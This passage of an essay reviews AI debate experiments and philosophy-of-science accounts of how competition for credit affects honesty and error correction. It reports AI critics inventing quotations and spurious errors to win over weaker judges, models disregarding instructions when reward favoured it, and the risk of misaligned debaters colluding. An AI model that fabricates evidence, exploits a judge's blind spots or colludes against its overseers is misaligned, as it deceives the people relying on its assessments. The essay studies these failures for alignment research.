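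This is some evidence that further rounds help, but the speeches were poor. The critic bluffed, sometimes inventing quotations from the solution, and the solver responded with accusations. The judge paid more attention to the mathematics after hearing both, though it is unclear why. There is little sign that the extra round narrowed the dispute, which it should do in theory.

Kenton and colleagues also tested how well a critic could do if its reward depended on the truth. They trained only the critic, using solutions from a fixed model. When they rewarded it for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent to provide a useful signal, or too hard to change.

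A model can recognise a mistake without being able to make the judge recognise it. In the ordinary game, the critic also has no reason to practise convincing the judge that a correct solution is correct. Training debaters better will not help much if the judge cannot tell a sound objection from an unsound one.

### Incentives and instructions

By default, the critic was instructed to act as an honest broker, confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge. In another version, it was instructed to present the strongest evidence against the solution. Both critics ended up behaving the same way because both received more reward for attacking.

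Incentives also overrode instructions to answer dishonestly. Kenton and colleagues told some solvers to give wrong answers. The solvers complied at first, sometimes revealing that they were supposed to be wrong. They later stopped following the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as solvers without it.

The critic, however, kept inventing errors when Kenton and colleagues told it to mislead the weakened judge, and the judge kept believing them. The solver still became about as accurate as it did with a critic given normal instructions, but the judge performed worse.

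The instructions affected the models' behavior only where the reward did not already determine it. This is encouraging if the judge usually rewards correct answers, because the solver then learns to answer correctly regardless of its prompt. But a developer cannot make a critic honest by instructing it to be, at least while dishonest criticism is rewarded.

### More accurate solvers and worse verdicts

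A solver can improve even as the judge gets worse. Suppose a judge at first accepts 80% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones. The critic then learns to raise spurious objections so effectively that the judge accepts only 30% of correct solutions and 15% of wrong ones. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but the solver is still twice as likely to win with a correct solution as with a wrong one, so training can keep making the solver more accurate.

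Something like this seems to have happened in an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker AI judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate while the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious critiques. In Kenton and colleagues' own experiment, debate reduced exploitation.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how hard the task was. In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the model could already solve most of the problems before training, and both it and the judge were already good at assessing solutions. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues had to weaken the model by limiting the length of its reasoning. In Kenton and colleagues' own experiment, the model still had a lot to learn about both solving and criticising. They also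 used more capable models and harder problems, and adjusted all the model's parameters in training.

This explanation is plausible, since a critic with few real errors to find can win mostly by inventing them. But it was offered after the fact, and the two experiments differ in too many ways to test it. The word limit may also matter, since Kenton and colleagues' critic exploited the judge without one. Both experiments indicate that a critic rewarded only for defeating the solver will look for ways to defeat correct solutions too.

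### Whether the critic has to be trained

Training both sides is expensive and unstable, so it would be useful to know whether an untrained critic is enough. Gould and colleagues (2026), of the research group Arcadia Alignment, studied this by selecting from a model's responses instead of training it. For each question, they generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A judge scored every pair of solution and critique, and the researchers calculated which solution would win if the solver picked the best of several.

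This procedure, called best-of-*N*, imitates some of the pressure of training. If the solver draws ten times at random from a pool of 50 solutions and keeps the one with the highest score, it has a probability of 1 − (49/50)¹⁰, or about 18%, of choosing the judge's favourite, compared with 2% for a single draw. The same calculation applies to the critic, which keeps the critique that hurts the solver most. The researchers could therefore increase the pressure on one side without changing it on the other.

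The experiment used 28 difficult questions about programming, visual puzzles and formal proof. Without a critic, stronger selection of the solver's answers made the programming solutions more convincing but less accurate, though it improved accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points. Adding a critic reduced exploitation in programming and formal proof, but selecting the critic's best attacks had no measurable effect on any of the three tasks. Letting the solver reply helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on formal proof, where giving it more room to think worked better.

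This looks like evidence against the need for competition, but in preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that critics that did not learn gave results no better than having no critic. They concluded that training the critic alongside the solver is essential.

Both findings could be right. Choosing the best of ten or twenty solutions puts much less pressure on a critic than a long training run, in which the solver could learn what a fixed critic tends to miss. Best-of-*N* also treats each question separately, so it cannot reinforce a trick that works across many questions, as training can. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limitation and notes that its method would not have detected a small benefit from a better critic.

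### Earlier training with hidden texts

Before 2026, researchers mostly trained debaters on questions about stories that the judge could not read. Ansh Radhakrishnan described one such attempt, which did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, in a 2023 progress update on work at Anthropic. Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024).

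Researchers had a model with 8 billion parameters debate copies of itself. On each of its turns, the debater being trained wrote two alternative speeches, and the researchers played out the rest of the debate from each one. They then trained the model to favour speeches that left the judge more confident in its side. Judges were four percentage points more accurate after debates between fully trained models than after debates between models that had only imitated earlier transcripts.

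When a lone adviser was trained in the same way, the judge sided with it more often (in 50% of cases, up from 36%) but became no more accurate. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as before, whereas the trained adviser seemed to quote less and mostly repeated itself. The debaters' success also carried over almost perfectly to a second judge not used in training, but the adviser's carried over much less well. This suggests that the debaters learned to give better evidence, while the adviser partly learned one judge's quirks.

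The debaters' replies to each other added little to judges' accuracy, however. Judges were right 68% of the time with one adviser, 75% when they read separate speeches for both answers, and 77% after a debate. The replies therefore accounted for at most two of the nine percentage points that debate added over a single adviser. Arnesen and colleagues think that the benefit came largely from judges seeing evidence for both sides, and that training against an opponent also discouraged crude tricks.

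The experiment could not show whether training makes debaters prefer the truth, because the researchers always assigned one debater the wrong answer. Quoting more is also especially helpful when the judge cannot see the text. Kenton and colleagues removed both the assigned wrong answers and the hidden text, so their small gain is more relevant to training an AI system than its size suggests.

### Rewarding accurate criticism

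A critic that is rewarded when the solver loses has a reason to invent flaws. Rewarding it for accurate verdicts instead does not completely solve this problem. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found this in *DeepSeekMath-V2* when they trained a model to assess mathematical proofs. Experts gave each proof a score *s* of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the model earned 1 − |*s′* − *s*| for predicting a score *s′*.

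Suppose a proof fails because of a gap in step 9, and the model scores it 0 but cites an error in step 3, which is sound. The model still earns the full reward because the score is right. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker, again using experts' ratings, to assess whether the alleged flaws exist and whether they justify the score. They multiplied the original reward by this checker's rating, so a correct score with worthless reasons earned no reward.

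The average quality of the criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. But the same checker measured this improvement and provided the reward, so some of the gain might reflect criticism that scored higher without being better.

They then used the same idea to train a model that writes proofs and assesses its own work. The proof counted for 76% of the reward and the self-assessment for 24%. A completely wrong proof earned 24% of the full reward if the model described the flaws accurately, and nothing if it claimed the proof was perfect. According to expert graders, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This shows that training on AI assessments can produce very good proofs, though the final system also used a great deal of computing power on each problem.

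Shao and colleagues did not use debate, and no model in their system gained from another's loss. Their method needs experts to assess some proofs and criticisms at the start, whereas debate is meant for cases where such assessments are scarce. In the last two rounds of training, however, they replaced the experts with repeated checks by the models, after finding that checking an alleged flaw was easier than finding one. A debate could use a similar checker to penalize critics for inventing errors, which a word limit does not do.

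### Tasks without answers and models with their own aims

All these experiments used questions whose answers the researchers could check. Debate is meant for questions such as whether a research plan is sensible, where a judge may have no decisive step to inspect. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones in such cases. They suggest keeping a more capable AI judge out of training and using its verdicts in place of the correct answers. This could reveal errors that only the weaker judge used in training makes, but it would miss any that both judges share.

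Mathematics may also have made the judge's task harder in one respect. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, but a solution with a bad step can still reach the right answer. When a critic found such a step, the judge might still have had to solve the problem itself, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary. For the same reason, a high score does not show that the solver's reasoning was sound.

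The experiments also do not cover models that have acquired dishonest aims through training. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win, and that models that were already misaligned could easily collude. They propose starting with models that do not yet have such aims and using debate to prevent the aims from developing. Their solvers did abandon an instruction to be wrong, but this is weak evidence that the proposal would work, because the solvers lost nothing by abandoning it. A model with a dishonest aim of its own might accept a lower reward to protect that aim.

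## How competition for credit can serve science

Human scientists also want jobs, prizes and recognition. One influential view is that this does little harm, because the reliability of science depends on how it rewards people, not on scientists being disinterested. If so, science is probably the best existing example of self-interested agents producing truth, and it may show what AI debate would need in order to do the same.

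Rewards could help science by spreading scientists across useful projects, giving them reasons to report findings honestly, or leading them to correct mistakes. An argument for one of these effects may not support the others. AI debate depends mainly on honesty and correction, since someone other than the debaters usually chooses the question.

### Policing by fellow experts

The sociologist Robert Merton described four norms of science in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942). One is disinterestedness. Merton thought scientists' motives varied a great deal, but that they had an incentive to behave in a disinterested way because other experts could check their work and punish them for false claims. He did not claim that scientists are unusually altruistic, and he saw no satisfactory evidence that they have more integrity than other people. Another norm, organised scepticism, requires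 scientists to suspend judgement on a claim while they examine the evidence and logic behind it.

Merton also explained why scientists care so much about being first. An inventor can own a patent, but anyone may use a scientific discovery once it is public, so the discoverer keeps only the recognition. Disputes over priority, such as the one between Newton and Leibniz over calculus, are therefore a normal result of how science works. This also encourages openness, because nobody gets recognition for a discovery they keep secret.

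Merton accepted that rivalry could tempt scientists to cheat, but he thought they would seldom succeed, because they would have to deceive other experts. He contrasted scientists with doctors and lawyers, whose clients often can't tell good work from bad. He expected scientists who deal mainly with the public to face the same temptation as doctors and lawyers.

Merton's argument is hard to apply to AI debate. Scientists want the approval of the same people who can spot their mistakes. In a debate, the opponent may be able to spot a mistake, but the reward comes from a judge who, like a doctor's patient, knows less than the people being judged.

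### Why scientists need each other's results

Merton's account covers honesty and correction, but it offers little explanation of why busy scientists would police each other. The philosopher David Hull proposed an answer in his book *Science as a Process* and summarised the theory in *A Mechanism and Its Metaphysics* (Hull, 1988). In this theory, scientists try to get others to accept their views and to credit them for those views. Few scientists have all the skills and knowledge their problems require, so they have to use each other's results.

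Scientists face a trade-off when they cite earlier work. A biologist who shows that her theory follows from well-known research makes it easier to accept, but also makes it look less original. If she cites nobody, it looks more original, but she loses that support, and the researchers she left out may ignore her work.

Scientists who use other people's results also have a stake in whether those results are accurate. Suppose a chemist publishes a wrong measurement, and three laboratories build on it. When their experiments fail, they will look for the cause, and their citations will help them trace it. Hull (1996), in *Why Scientists Behave Scientifically*, pointed out that citations let scientists assign blame as well as credit, and that people whose work has suffered are very likely to retaliate.

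But scientists do not check everything they build on. Hull thought that doing so would slow science drastically. In his account, they usually accept results that support their own research, test results that threaten it, and search for errors when something goes wrong. This suggests that science corrects the errors that interfere with someone's work, and that a false result could survive for a long time if nobody uses it or if it suits everyone who does.

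Hull supported his theory by comparing two kinds of misconduct, which he called stealing and lying. Stealing, or taking credit for someone else's work, hurts the person who did the work but leaves the result just as useful to everyone else. Lying, which for Hull includes publishing careless work, hurts anyone who relies on the results. He claimed that scientists punish lying much more severely than stealing, and that lying is rarer for that reason. We would expect this difference in punishment if scientists punished misconduct mainly to protect their own research.

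Hull's main example was Cyril Burt, a British psychologist known for his work on the inheritance of intelligence. According to Hull, scientists were not very concerned when they thought Burt had only taken credit for his assistants' work. They became much more anxious when he appeared to have invented both the assistants and their results, because this cast doubt on research that relied on his figures.

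The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thought the case counted against Hull. In *Are Scientists Agents in Scientific Change?*, she pointed out that several psychologists who had used Burt's data were in a position to know how bad it was long before other scientists were. If injured users punish lying, these psychologists should have raised the alarm, or at least stopped using the data. Other researchers, whom the data had not harmed, went to great trouble to find out whether Burt had been dishonest or just careless.

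Heyes's objection seems to reveal a gap in the theory. Scientists who need to use other people's results have a motive to check them, and those who find an error before publishing have every reason to expose it. But a scientist who has already published several papers based on the error may lose more by exposing it than by staying quiet, and so may have a motive to protect the result.

Hull's partial solution is that the most severe tests usually come from opponents. Their careers do not suffer if a rival's theory turns out to be false, and they are likely to question assumptions that the rival has never noticed. This part of his account is the closest to AI debate, but it depends on opponents having different assumptions as well as different interests. Two copies of one model with opposed rewards differ only in their interests.

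It is also unclear how far Hull's evidence generalises. Heyes notes that he mainly studied zoologists who classify species. Their naming rules emphasise priority, which may make them care more about credit than other scientists do. Historical records also tend to cover people who received recognition, and that recognition may have made them want more. She suggests that scientists may want others to use their ideas, with or without credit, which is a less selfish motive and would explain many of the same observations.

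Hull's best evidence that credit matters comes from the French Academy of Sciences, which tried and failed to have its members work in relative anonymity for the common good. Under its revised constitution of 1699, each member was to enrich the academy with his discoveries and improve himself at the same time. Hull knew of a few similar failures, but he accepted that other ways of organising science might work.

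### Ten scientists and two methods

Credit may also affect which projects scientists choose. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists who want to discover the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that the photographs are more promising, so every chemist uses them. But only building models would have worked, so they still haven't found the structure. In a neighbouring country, the chemists care only about winning a prize for the discovery, and some of them build models because fewer competitors are using that method.

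An example that uses one of Kitcher's formulas with made-up numbers shows how competition for credit can help. Ten scientists choose between two methods. Method A has a 60% chance of being the right one, method B has a 30% chance, and there is a 10% chance that neither is. If *n* people work on the right method, they succeed with probability 1 − 0.5ⁿ, so one person has a 50% chance and two have a 75% chance. If a method succeeds, everyone who worked on it has an equal chance of getting the prize.

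| Scientists on A and B | Chance that someone succeeds | Chance of the prize for each person on A | Chance of the prize for each person on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 59.9% | 6.0% | – |
| 9 and 1 | 74.9% | 6.7% | 15.0% |
| 8 and 2 | 82.3% | 7.5% | 11.3% |
| 7 and 3 | 85.8% | 8.5% | 8.8% |
| 6 and 4 | 87.2% | 9.8% | 7.0% |
| 5 and 5 | 87.2% | 11.6% | 5.8% |

If everyone starts on A, the first person to switch to B raises her chance of the prize from 6.0% to 15.0%. A second and a third person also gain by switching, but a fourth would not, because she would have an 8.5% chance if she stayed on A and 7.0% if she moved to B. Nobody on B gains by going back either, because an eighth person on A would have a 7.5% chance, compared with 8.8% on B. The split of seven on A and three on B is therefore an equilibrium. Without caring about the community's success, the scientists have raised its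 chance from about 60% to 86%.

They still fall slightly short of the best possible result, 87.2%. The seventh person on A raises that method's chance of success by only half a percentage point, while her absence from B lowers its chance by almost two points. She stays on A because working there gives her an 8.5% chance of the prize, mostly by reducing her colleagues' chances.

### Would truth-seekers do the same?

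Kitcher's comparison seems unfair to people who want the truth. His truth-seekers all choose the method that looks best by itself, but a sensible truth-seeker would choose the one where she could contribute most. In the example, the tenth person on A adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the community's chance of success, but would add 15 points on B. If all ten scientists chose this way, they would settle on one of the two best splits and do slightly better than the credit-seekers.

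*Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”*, an online post, similarly objects that a neglected method can attract a truth-seeker because it offers a better chance of learning something new. The post also questions Kitcher's opening example, in which every chemist changes sides when the evidence for a theory rises from 49% to 51%. Reasonable scientists would probably suspend judgement and explore both theories.

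Kitcher had anticipated part of this. He accepted that scientists could choose their work to give the community the best chance of success, but he called this an altruistic ideal, different from the usual idea of individual rationality. He wanted to know how well real people, who are only partly altruistic, could do. His argument shows that a desire for credit can substitute fairly well for public spirit, but not that credit-seekers do better than public-spirited scientists.

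Self-interest can also leave everyone stuck on the same method. Suppose B is useless unless at least three people work on it, but three people are certain to succeed if it is the right method. If everyone is working on A, a single person who switches to B has no chance of the prize, so nobody switches. Kitcher's solution was to have the head of a laboratory move several people at once. In this example, three people who moved together would each raise their chance of the prize from 6% to 10%, and the community's chance of success would rise from 60% to almost 90%. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) argues more generally that a good division of labour depends on institutions inside and outside science, and not only on something like an invisible hand.

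Kitcher's model is about the choice of projects. It cannot explain honesty or the correction of errors, because he assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer once someone finds it. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) similarly points out that the argument assumes findings can be replicated, and claims that the reward system discourages people from checking them.

### Why only the first discoverer gets the credit

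In Kitcher's example, only one method can succeed, so it makes no difference which is faster. In real science, two teams often make the same discovery, and the priority rule gives the credit to whoever was first. This can seem unfair when the other team worked just as hard and was only a week behind. Michael Strevens defended the rule in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) as a way to allocate effort among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible.

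A second discovery of the same thing usually adds very little. Suppose two teams are looking for the same vaccine in different ways. The first has an 80% chance of success and the second has a 50% chance, independently of each other, so society has a 90% chance of getting a vaccine. If every successful team received a prize, the second team would have a 50% chance of winning one, even though its work raises society's chance of a vaccine by only ten percentage points.

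Now suppose that only the first team to succeed gets the prize, and that the two teams are equally likely to be first if both succeed. The stronger team's chance of a prize falls from 80% to 60%, and the weaker team's falls from 50% to 30%. The weaker team loses a larger share of its expected reward, so scientists have more reason to join the stronger one. But they still have some reason to join the weaker one, because it may be the only one to succeed.

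Like Kitcher's argument, this mainly explains how scientists choose projects. The rule also gives scientists a reason to publish quickly, which is good for openness but can be bad for accuracy. Publication alone does not bring the full reward, which offers some protection against errors. *Priority of discovery in the life sciences* distinguishes disclosure, when a scientist makes a finding public, from validation, when the community decides whether it is correct and interesting. Reputation and career rewards follow validation, so a scientist who is first with a mistake may gain nothing in the end. However, validation often takes longest for the most novel discoveries.

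The rule may also work differently in practice. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, question Strevens's explanation because of how news spreads through a scientific community. If a famous chemist and an unknown one make the same discovery in the same month, most people may hear about the famous chemist's work first and give her the credit. The reward then depends partly on being well connected, which weakens the incentive for less connected scientists.

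### Credit from a well-informed audience

In *An Economic Model of Scientific Activity and Truth Acquisition* (1991), Alvin Goldman and Moshe Shaked compared scientists who seek credit with scientists who seek truth. In their model, credit-seekers choose experiments that will change their colleagues' opinions, while truth-seekers choose experiments that will bring those opinions closer to the truth. The truth-seekers do somewhat better, but under suitable assumptions the credit-seekers also improve the community's beliefs.

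The desire for credit can lead a scientist to the same choice as the desire for truth. Suppose her colleagues think a hypothesis is 50% likely. She can run a careful experiment, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, or a quick one, which gives the right answer 60% of the time. If her colleagues know these figures, the careful experiment will move their opinion by 40 percentage points, to 90% or 10%, and the quick one will move it by only 10. If she gets credit for changing minds, she should choose the careful experiment, as a truth-seeker would.

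But suppose her colleagues wrongly believe that the quick experiment is right 95% of the time. It will then move their opinion by 45 points and earn her more credit than the careful one. They will end up 95% confident in a result that is wrong 40% of the time. She hasn't lied about the result, but her choice of experiment exploits a systematic error in her audience's judgment, just as a debater can exploit a judge's errors.

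This argument explains why someone seeking credit might choose informative experiments and, to the extent that colleagues can tell when a report is unreliable, why they might report honestly. It does not explain how those colleagues became good at assessing evidence, which is the main ability a weak judge lacks.

### Settling disputes with evidence

In his later book, *The Knowledge Machine* (2020), Strevens claims that modern science depends on an "iron rule" that scientists must settle disputes by empirical testing. In private, a physicist may prefer a theory because it is beautiful or fits her religion, but in her published arguments only empirical evidence counts.

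Strevens thinks the iron rule works by directing ambition. Careful measurement is slow and boring, so people who want to win an argument would often choose philosophical reasoning or clever rhetoric if these could succeed. The rule leaves measurement as their only way to win. One of his examples is the race between Roger Guillemin and Andrew Schally to identify a hormone produced in the brain. Their teams spent years extracting tiny amounts of it from huge numbers of animal brains, which few people would do out of curiosity alone.

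Scientists do not have to be impartial for this process to work. Strevens accepts that they often interpret evidence to suit their own theories, but he expects their disagreements to narrow as more detailed evidence leaves less room for convenient interpretations. His argument is therefore mainly about how science corrects errors, though it also explains why scientists choose tedious projects. The process he describes depends on scientists reporting their measurements honestly, but it gives them little reason to do so.

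*Strevens on scientific explanation*, an online post, argues that competition would work almost as well without the iron rule, as long as scientists rewarded progress towards the truth without bias. Scientists could then compete to find any kind of compelling evidence. Mathematics seems to support this, since formal proof is very reliable and does not involve experiments.

But unbiased rewards are hard to achieve. Checking whether someone predicted a measurement correctly is much easier than judging whether one theory is more elegant than another. A narrow rule can be useful because biased people can apply it in roughly the same way. Formal proof has the same advantage, which suggests that a test need not be empirical as long as opponents can agree on it.

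A debate judge who counts only quotations that a program has verified follows a similar rule. But such a rule can exclude relevant evidence. In the 2018 experiment with images of digits, for instance, the rule against showing blank pixels made some lies harder to refute.

### Conclusions that their authors don't believe

In the hypothetical example of the ten scientists, a scientist working on method B thinks it has only a 30% chance of being right. She may still have to write papers in its favour. This looks dishonest if publishing a conclusion is like telling a friend it is true.

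Haixin Dang and Liam Kofi Bright reject that comparison in *Scientific Conclusions Need Not Be Accurate, Justified, or Believed by Their Authors* (2021). Most scientific conclusions are probably at least slightly wrong, so nearly every scientist would break a rule against publishing inaccurate ones. Some members of a large group of co-authors may not believe everything in their paper. And a scientist may reasonably publish a conclusion that fits her new data even if her other knowledge makes her doubt it. Other scientists can then assess it alongside the rest of the evidence.

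If Dang and Bright are right, a scientific community needs its members to be honest about their observations more than about how certain they are of their theories. The geologist Alexander du Toit kept defending continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, despite seemingly strong physical arguments against it. Kitcher thinks it was good for geology that a few people did this. Other geologists could reject du Toit's conclusions and still use his observations, as long as he reported them accurately.

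This makes it easier to defend asking an AI debater to argue for an answer it would not choose. Mill wanted to hear from people who believed what they said, but on Dang and Bright's view this isn't essential if everyone understands what the speaker is doing. Their view does not excuse a debater that invents a quotation, as some of the critics trained by Kenton and colleagues did. Dang and Bright address which theories people can defend and what counts as honest, but they don't explain why someone who wants to win would report the evidence honestly.

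### Biased speakers and demanding listeners

In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber offered a psychological explanation of how biased people can correct each other. They argued that human reasoning evolved mainly for persuading others with arguments and for evaluating the arguments others make. People making a case tend to look for support and miss objections. They are better at evaluating other people's arguments, especially when they care more about the truth than about winning.

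Competition between scientists can be an efficient division of labour. One person looks for everything in favour of a theory and another looks for everything against it, so neither has to do both. When one person reasons alone, nobody else raises objections, and more thinking may only make her more confident in her first opinion.

Evidence for this theory includes experiments with a logic puzzle. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose E alone or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel on the back of the 7 would break the rule, whereas nothing on the back of the 4 could. In an experiment by Moshman and Geil (1998), about 9% of people working alone solved the puzzle, compared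 with about 75% of groups that discussed it.

That result is much more encouraging than the one from Carro and colleagues, who found that group discussion after a debate did not improve judges' accuracy. Discussion may have helped more with the card puzzle because almost anyone can recognise the right answer after hearing the explanation. Someone who chose the 4 doesn't have to trust the person who chose the 7, because she can work through the possibilities herself.

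Mercier and Sperber's theory helps explain how science corrects errors even if individual scientists aren't impartial. It also fits Hull's observation that the most severe tests come from opponents. But a good listener needs to understand the subject as well as want the truth. Scientists reading a rival's paper often have the training to understand it, while a judge hearing two AI systems debate an unfamiliar branch of mathematics may be unable to evaluate the objections, however carefully she listens.

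## When competition for credit produces false results

Scientists usually get credit for a result before anyone knows whether it will hold up. A hiring committee can count a candidate's papers in minutes, but other researchers may need years to find out which are right. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) cites figures showing that evolutionary biologists hired in 2013 by the CNRS, the French national research agency, had published 22 papers on average, compared with 12.5 for those hired in 2005. If committees reward the number of papers, ambition may lead scientists towards whatever produces papers, including mistaken results.

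### Honest laboratories and careless methods

Smaldino and McElreath argue that competition for credit can make science less reliable even if every scientist is honest. Laboratories use different methods, and some methods lead to more publications. Students from successful laboratories take those methods with them when they start their own, and other scientists imitate them. The methods that produce the most papers therefore spread, even if nobody chooses them for that reason.

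Their simulation has 100 laboratories and works as follows:

1. In each round, a laboratory may start a study. More careful laboratories take longer over each study, so they start fewer.
2. The laboratory tests a hypothesis. Only 10% of new hypotheses are true.
3. If the result is positive, the laboratory publishes it and earns credit. Nobody publishes negative results about new hypotheses.
4. At the end of the round, the program picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then picks ten more, and the one with the most credit founds a new laboratory, which copies its methods with small random changes.

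A laboratory's power, *W*, is its chance of getting a positive result when the hypothesis is true. When the hypothesis is false, that chance is *W* / [1 + (1 − *W*)*e*], where *e* is the care the laboratory takes, on a scale from 1 to 100. If *W* is 0.8, a laboratory gets positive results for 5% of the false hypotheses it tests when *e* is 75, and for 20% when *e* is 15. The table shows what these formulas imply for 100 rounds of testing new hypotheses.

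| | Careful laboratory (*e* = 75) | Careless laboratory (*e* = 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 62.5 | 76.5 |
| True findings published | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| False findings published | 2.8 | 13.8 |
| Total papers | 7.8 | 19.9 |

The careless laboratory publishes about two and a half times as many papers, mostly because it makes more mistakes. It also makes slightly more true discoveries, but readers can't tell which of its findings are true. When Smaldino and McElreath held statistical power constant and let the level of care change, care declined over time and a growing share of published findings were false.

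Smaldino and McElreath also looked for signs of this process in real science. The psychologist Jacob Cohen had complained in 1962 that most psychology studies were too small to detect the effects being studied. They gathered 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, with no sign of improvement over the period. This fits their theory, but a shortage of money for larger studies could also explain it, and they accept that the evidence is not conclusive.

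### What replication failed to prevent

Smaldino and McElreath tested whether other scientists would catch the careless laboratories by repeating their studies, using assumptions that favored replication. Journals published every replication, and each one earned half as much credit as a new finding. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit it had earned for that finding.

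The share of studies that were replications rose slowly from 1% to about 8%, but care declined much faster. When Smaldino and McElreath fixed the share at 25% and at 50%, care declined more slowly but still ended up near the minimum.

They attribute this to luck. In a simpler version of the model with two kinds of laboratory, enough replication made the careful ones score higher on average. But a few careless laboratories were never caught, and these had the highest scores. When the most successful laboratories train most of the next generation, these lucky few affect the outcome more than the average scores do.

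The simulation may understate how much replication helps, though. A laboratory lasts about 100 rounds, but replicators choose at random from up to a million past results, which 100 laboratories would need at least 10,000 rounds to publish. Once the literature has filled up, nearly all replications should therefore test results from laboratories that have already closed and have no credit left to lose. Real replications mostly test recent work. The argument about luck doesn't have this problem, because all the laboratories in the simpler version still exist when others check their findings.

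Smaldino and McElreath also acknowledge that many committees consider the quality of a scientist's work. Their model shows what happens if committees reward quantity and nothing counteracts that incentive.

### Publishing before a result is secure

Heesen (2018), in *Why the Reward Structure of Science Makes Reproducibility Problems Inevitable*, argues that a scientist who wants credit will usually stop checking her work too early. In his model, she chooses a probability *p* that her result will hold up, and publishes once she reaches it. A higher *p* takes more time. In his example, her speed is 1 − *p*², so each equal increase in *p* slows her more than the last.

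Suppose she could finish ten studies in a few years if she didn't care whether any of them were right. Journals accept 80% of papers with sound results and 40% of papers with wrong ones. A published sound result earns her one unit of credit and is worth one unit to society. A published wrong result still earns her half a unit, because people go on citing it, but it costs society half a unit, because other scientists waste time on it. Her total credit is then

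10(1 − *p*²)[0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*)],

and the total value to society is the same except that the plus sign inside the square brackets becomes a minus.

| Chance that each result holds up | Studies finished | Credit to the scientist | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 7.7 | 3.76 | 2.15 |
| 65% | 5.8 | 3.41 | 2.60 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 2.45 | 2.16 |

A researcher earns the most credit by publishing when she is only 48% sure, but society would do best if she waited until she was 65% sure. Waiting that long would reduce her credit by about 9%. Too much caution would also be bad for society, because if she waited until she was 80% sure, she would finish so few studies that their total value would be about the same as at 48%.

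The numbers are invented, but Heesen proves that a credit-seeker never aims for more certainty than is best for society, and normally aims for less. The proof assumes that reviewers sometimes accept wrong results, and that a wrong result brings its author more credit than the result is worth to society. Both assumptions seem realistic. The model doesn't include fraud, selective reporting or journals' preference for positive results, so eliminating these would not remove the incentive to rush.

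If reviewers never accepted a wrong result, the scientist's interests would match society's, and both would favour 58% in this example. But to do that, reviewers would have to predict perfectly which results will hold up. Abolishing peer review wouldn't help, because scientists would still have to decide quickly what to read and cite. The judge in an AI debate has much the same difficulty, because it must give a verdict during training, even if a flaw would only come to light later.

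### Lying for the sake of the truth

Even if ambition causes these problems, scientists who care more about the truth might not be more honest. *On Fraud* (Bright, 2016) shows that someone who wants others to believe the truth can have a reason to lie. That reason could remain even if scientists followed W. E. B. Du Bois, who argued in 1898 that science should have only one aim, the discovery of truth.

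Suppose three economists study whether raising the minimum wage increases unemployment, and their colleagues will believe whichever answer most of the three papers support. One economist's data indicate "yes", but based on everything else she knows, she thinks the data are misleading and the answer is "no". She expects the other two papers to disagree with each other, so hers will decide what their colleagues believe.

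If she only wants credit for being on the winning side, she will get it whichever answer she publishes, so even a small risk of being caught is enough to make her report her real result. But if she wants her colleagues to believe the truth, she has a reason to fake her result and publish "no", which Bright calls a noble lie.

Now suppose she expects the answer in both of the other papers to be "no". The credit-seeker has a reason to fake her result so that she can join the winning side, but the truth-seeker doesn't, because her paper won't change what anyone believes. So a concern for truth can prevent fraud when a paper makes no difference and encourage it when a paper is decisive. Bright worries that the most influential scientists would be the most tempted to commit fraud.

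Bright also found that scientists who want both credit and truth have a reason to lie in more situations than those who want only truth, which partly supports Du Bois. Truth-seekers have no reason to lie if they are extremely confident in their own results. But they would have to trust those results even when everyone else in the field disagreed, which is not a good habit to encourage.

As a historical parallel, Bright mentions the makers of seventeenth- and eighteenth-century scientific atlases. Many drew an idealised specimen instead of the one in front of them because they feared readers would mistake one plant's peculiarities for features of the species. They did this openly, so it wasn't fraud, but the motive was similar.

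The model leaves out the obvious alternative of publishing the real data and explaining why they may be misleading. Dang and Bright's later view, that scientists needn't believe their own conclusions, would allow this. Bright's theorems also don't establish how often scientists tell noble lies, but they do show that devotion to truth doesn't guarantee honest reporting. If ten economists adjusted their results to fit a belief they already shared, readers would mistake that belief for ten pieces of evidence. An AI debater that wanted the judge to reach the right answer could likewise have a reason to invent a quotation.

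### How often published findings hold up

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported trying to replicate 100 psychology studies. It succeeded with 39% of them, according to the New York Times (2026). Heesen mentions later projects that replicated about 60% of social science experiments and 70% of experimental philosophy studies.

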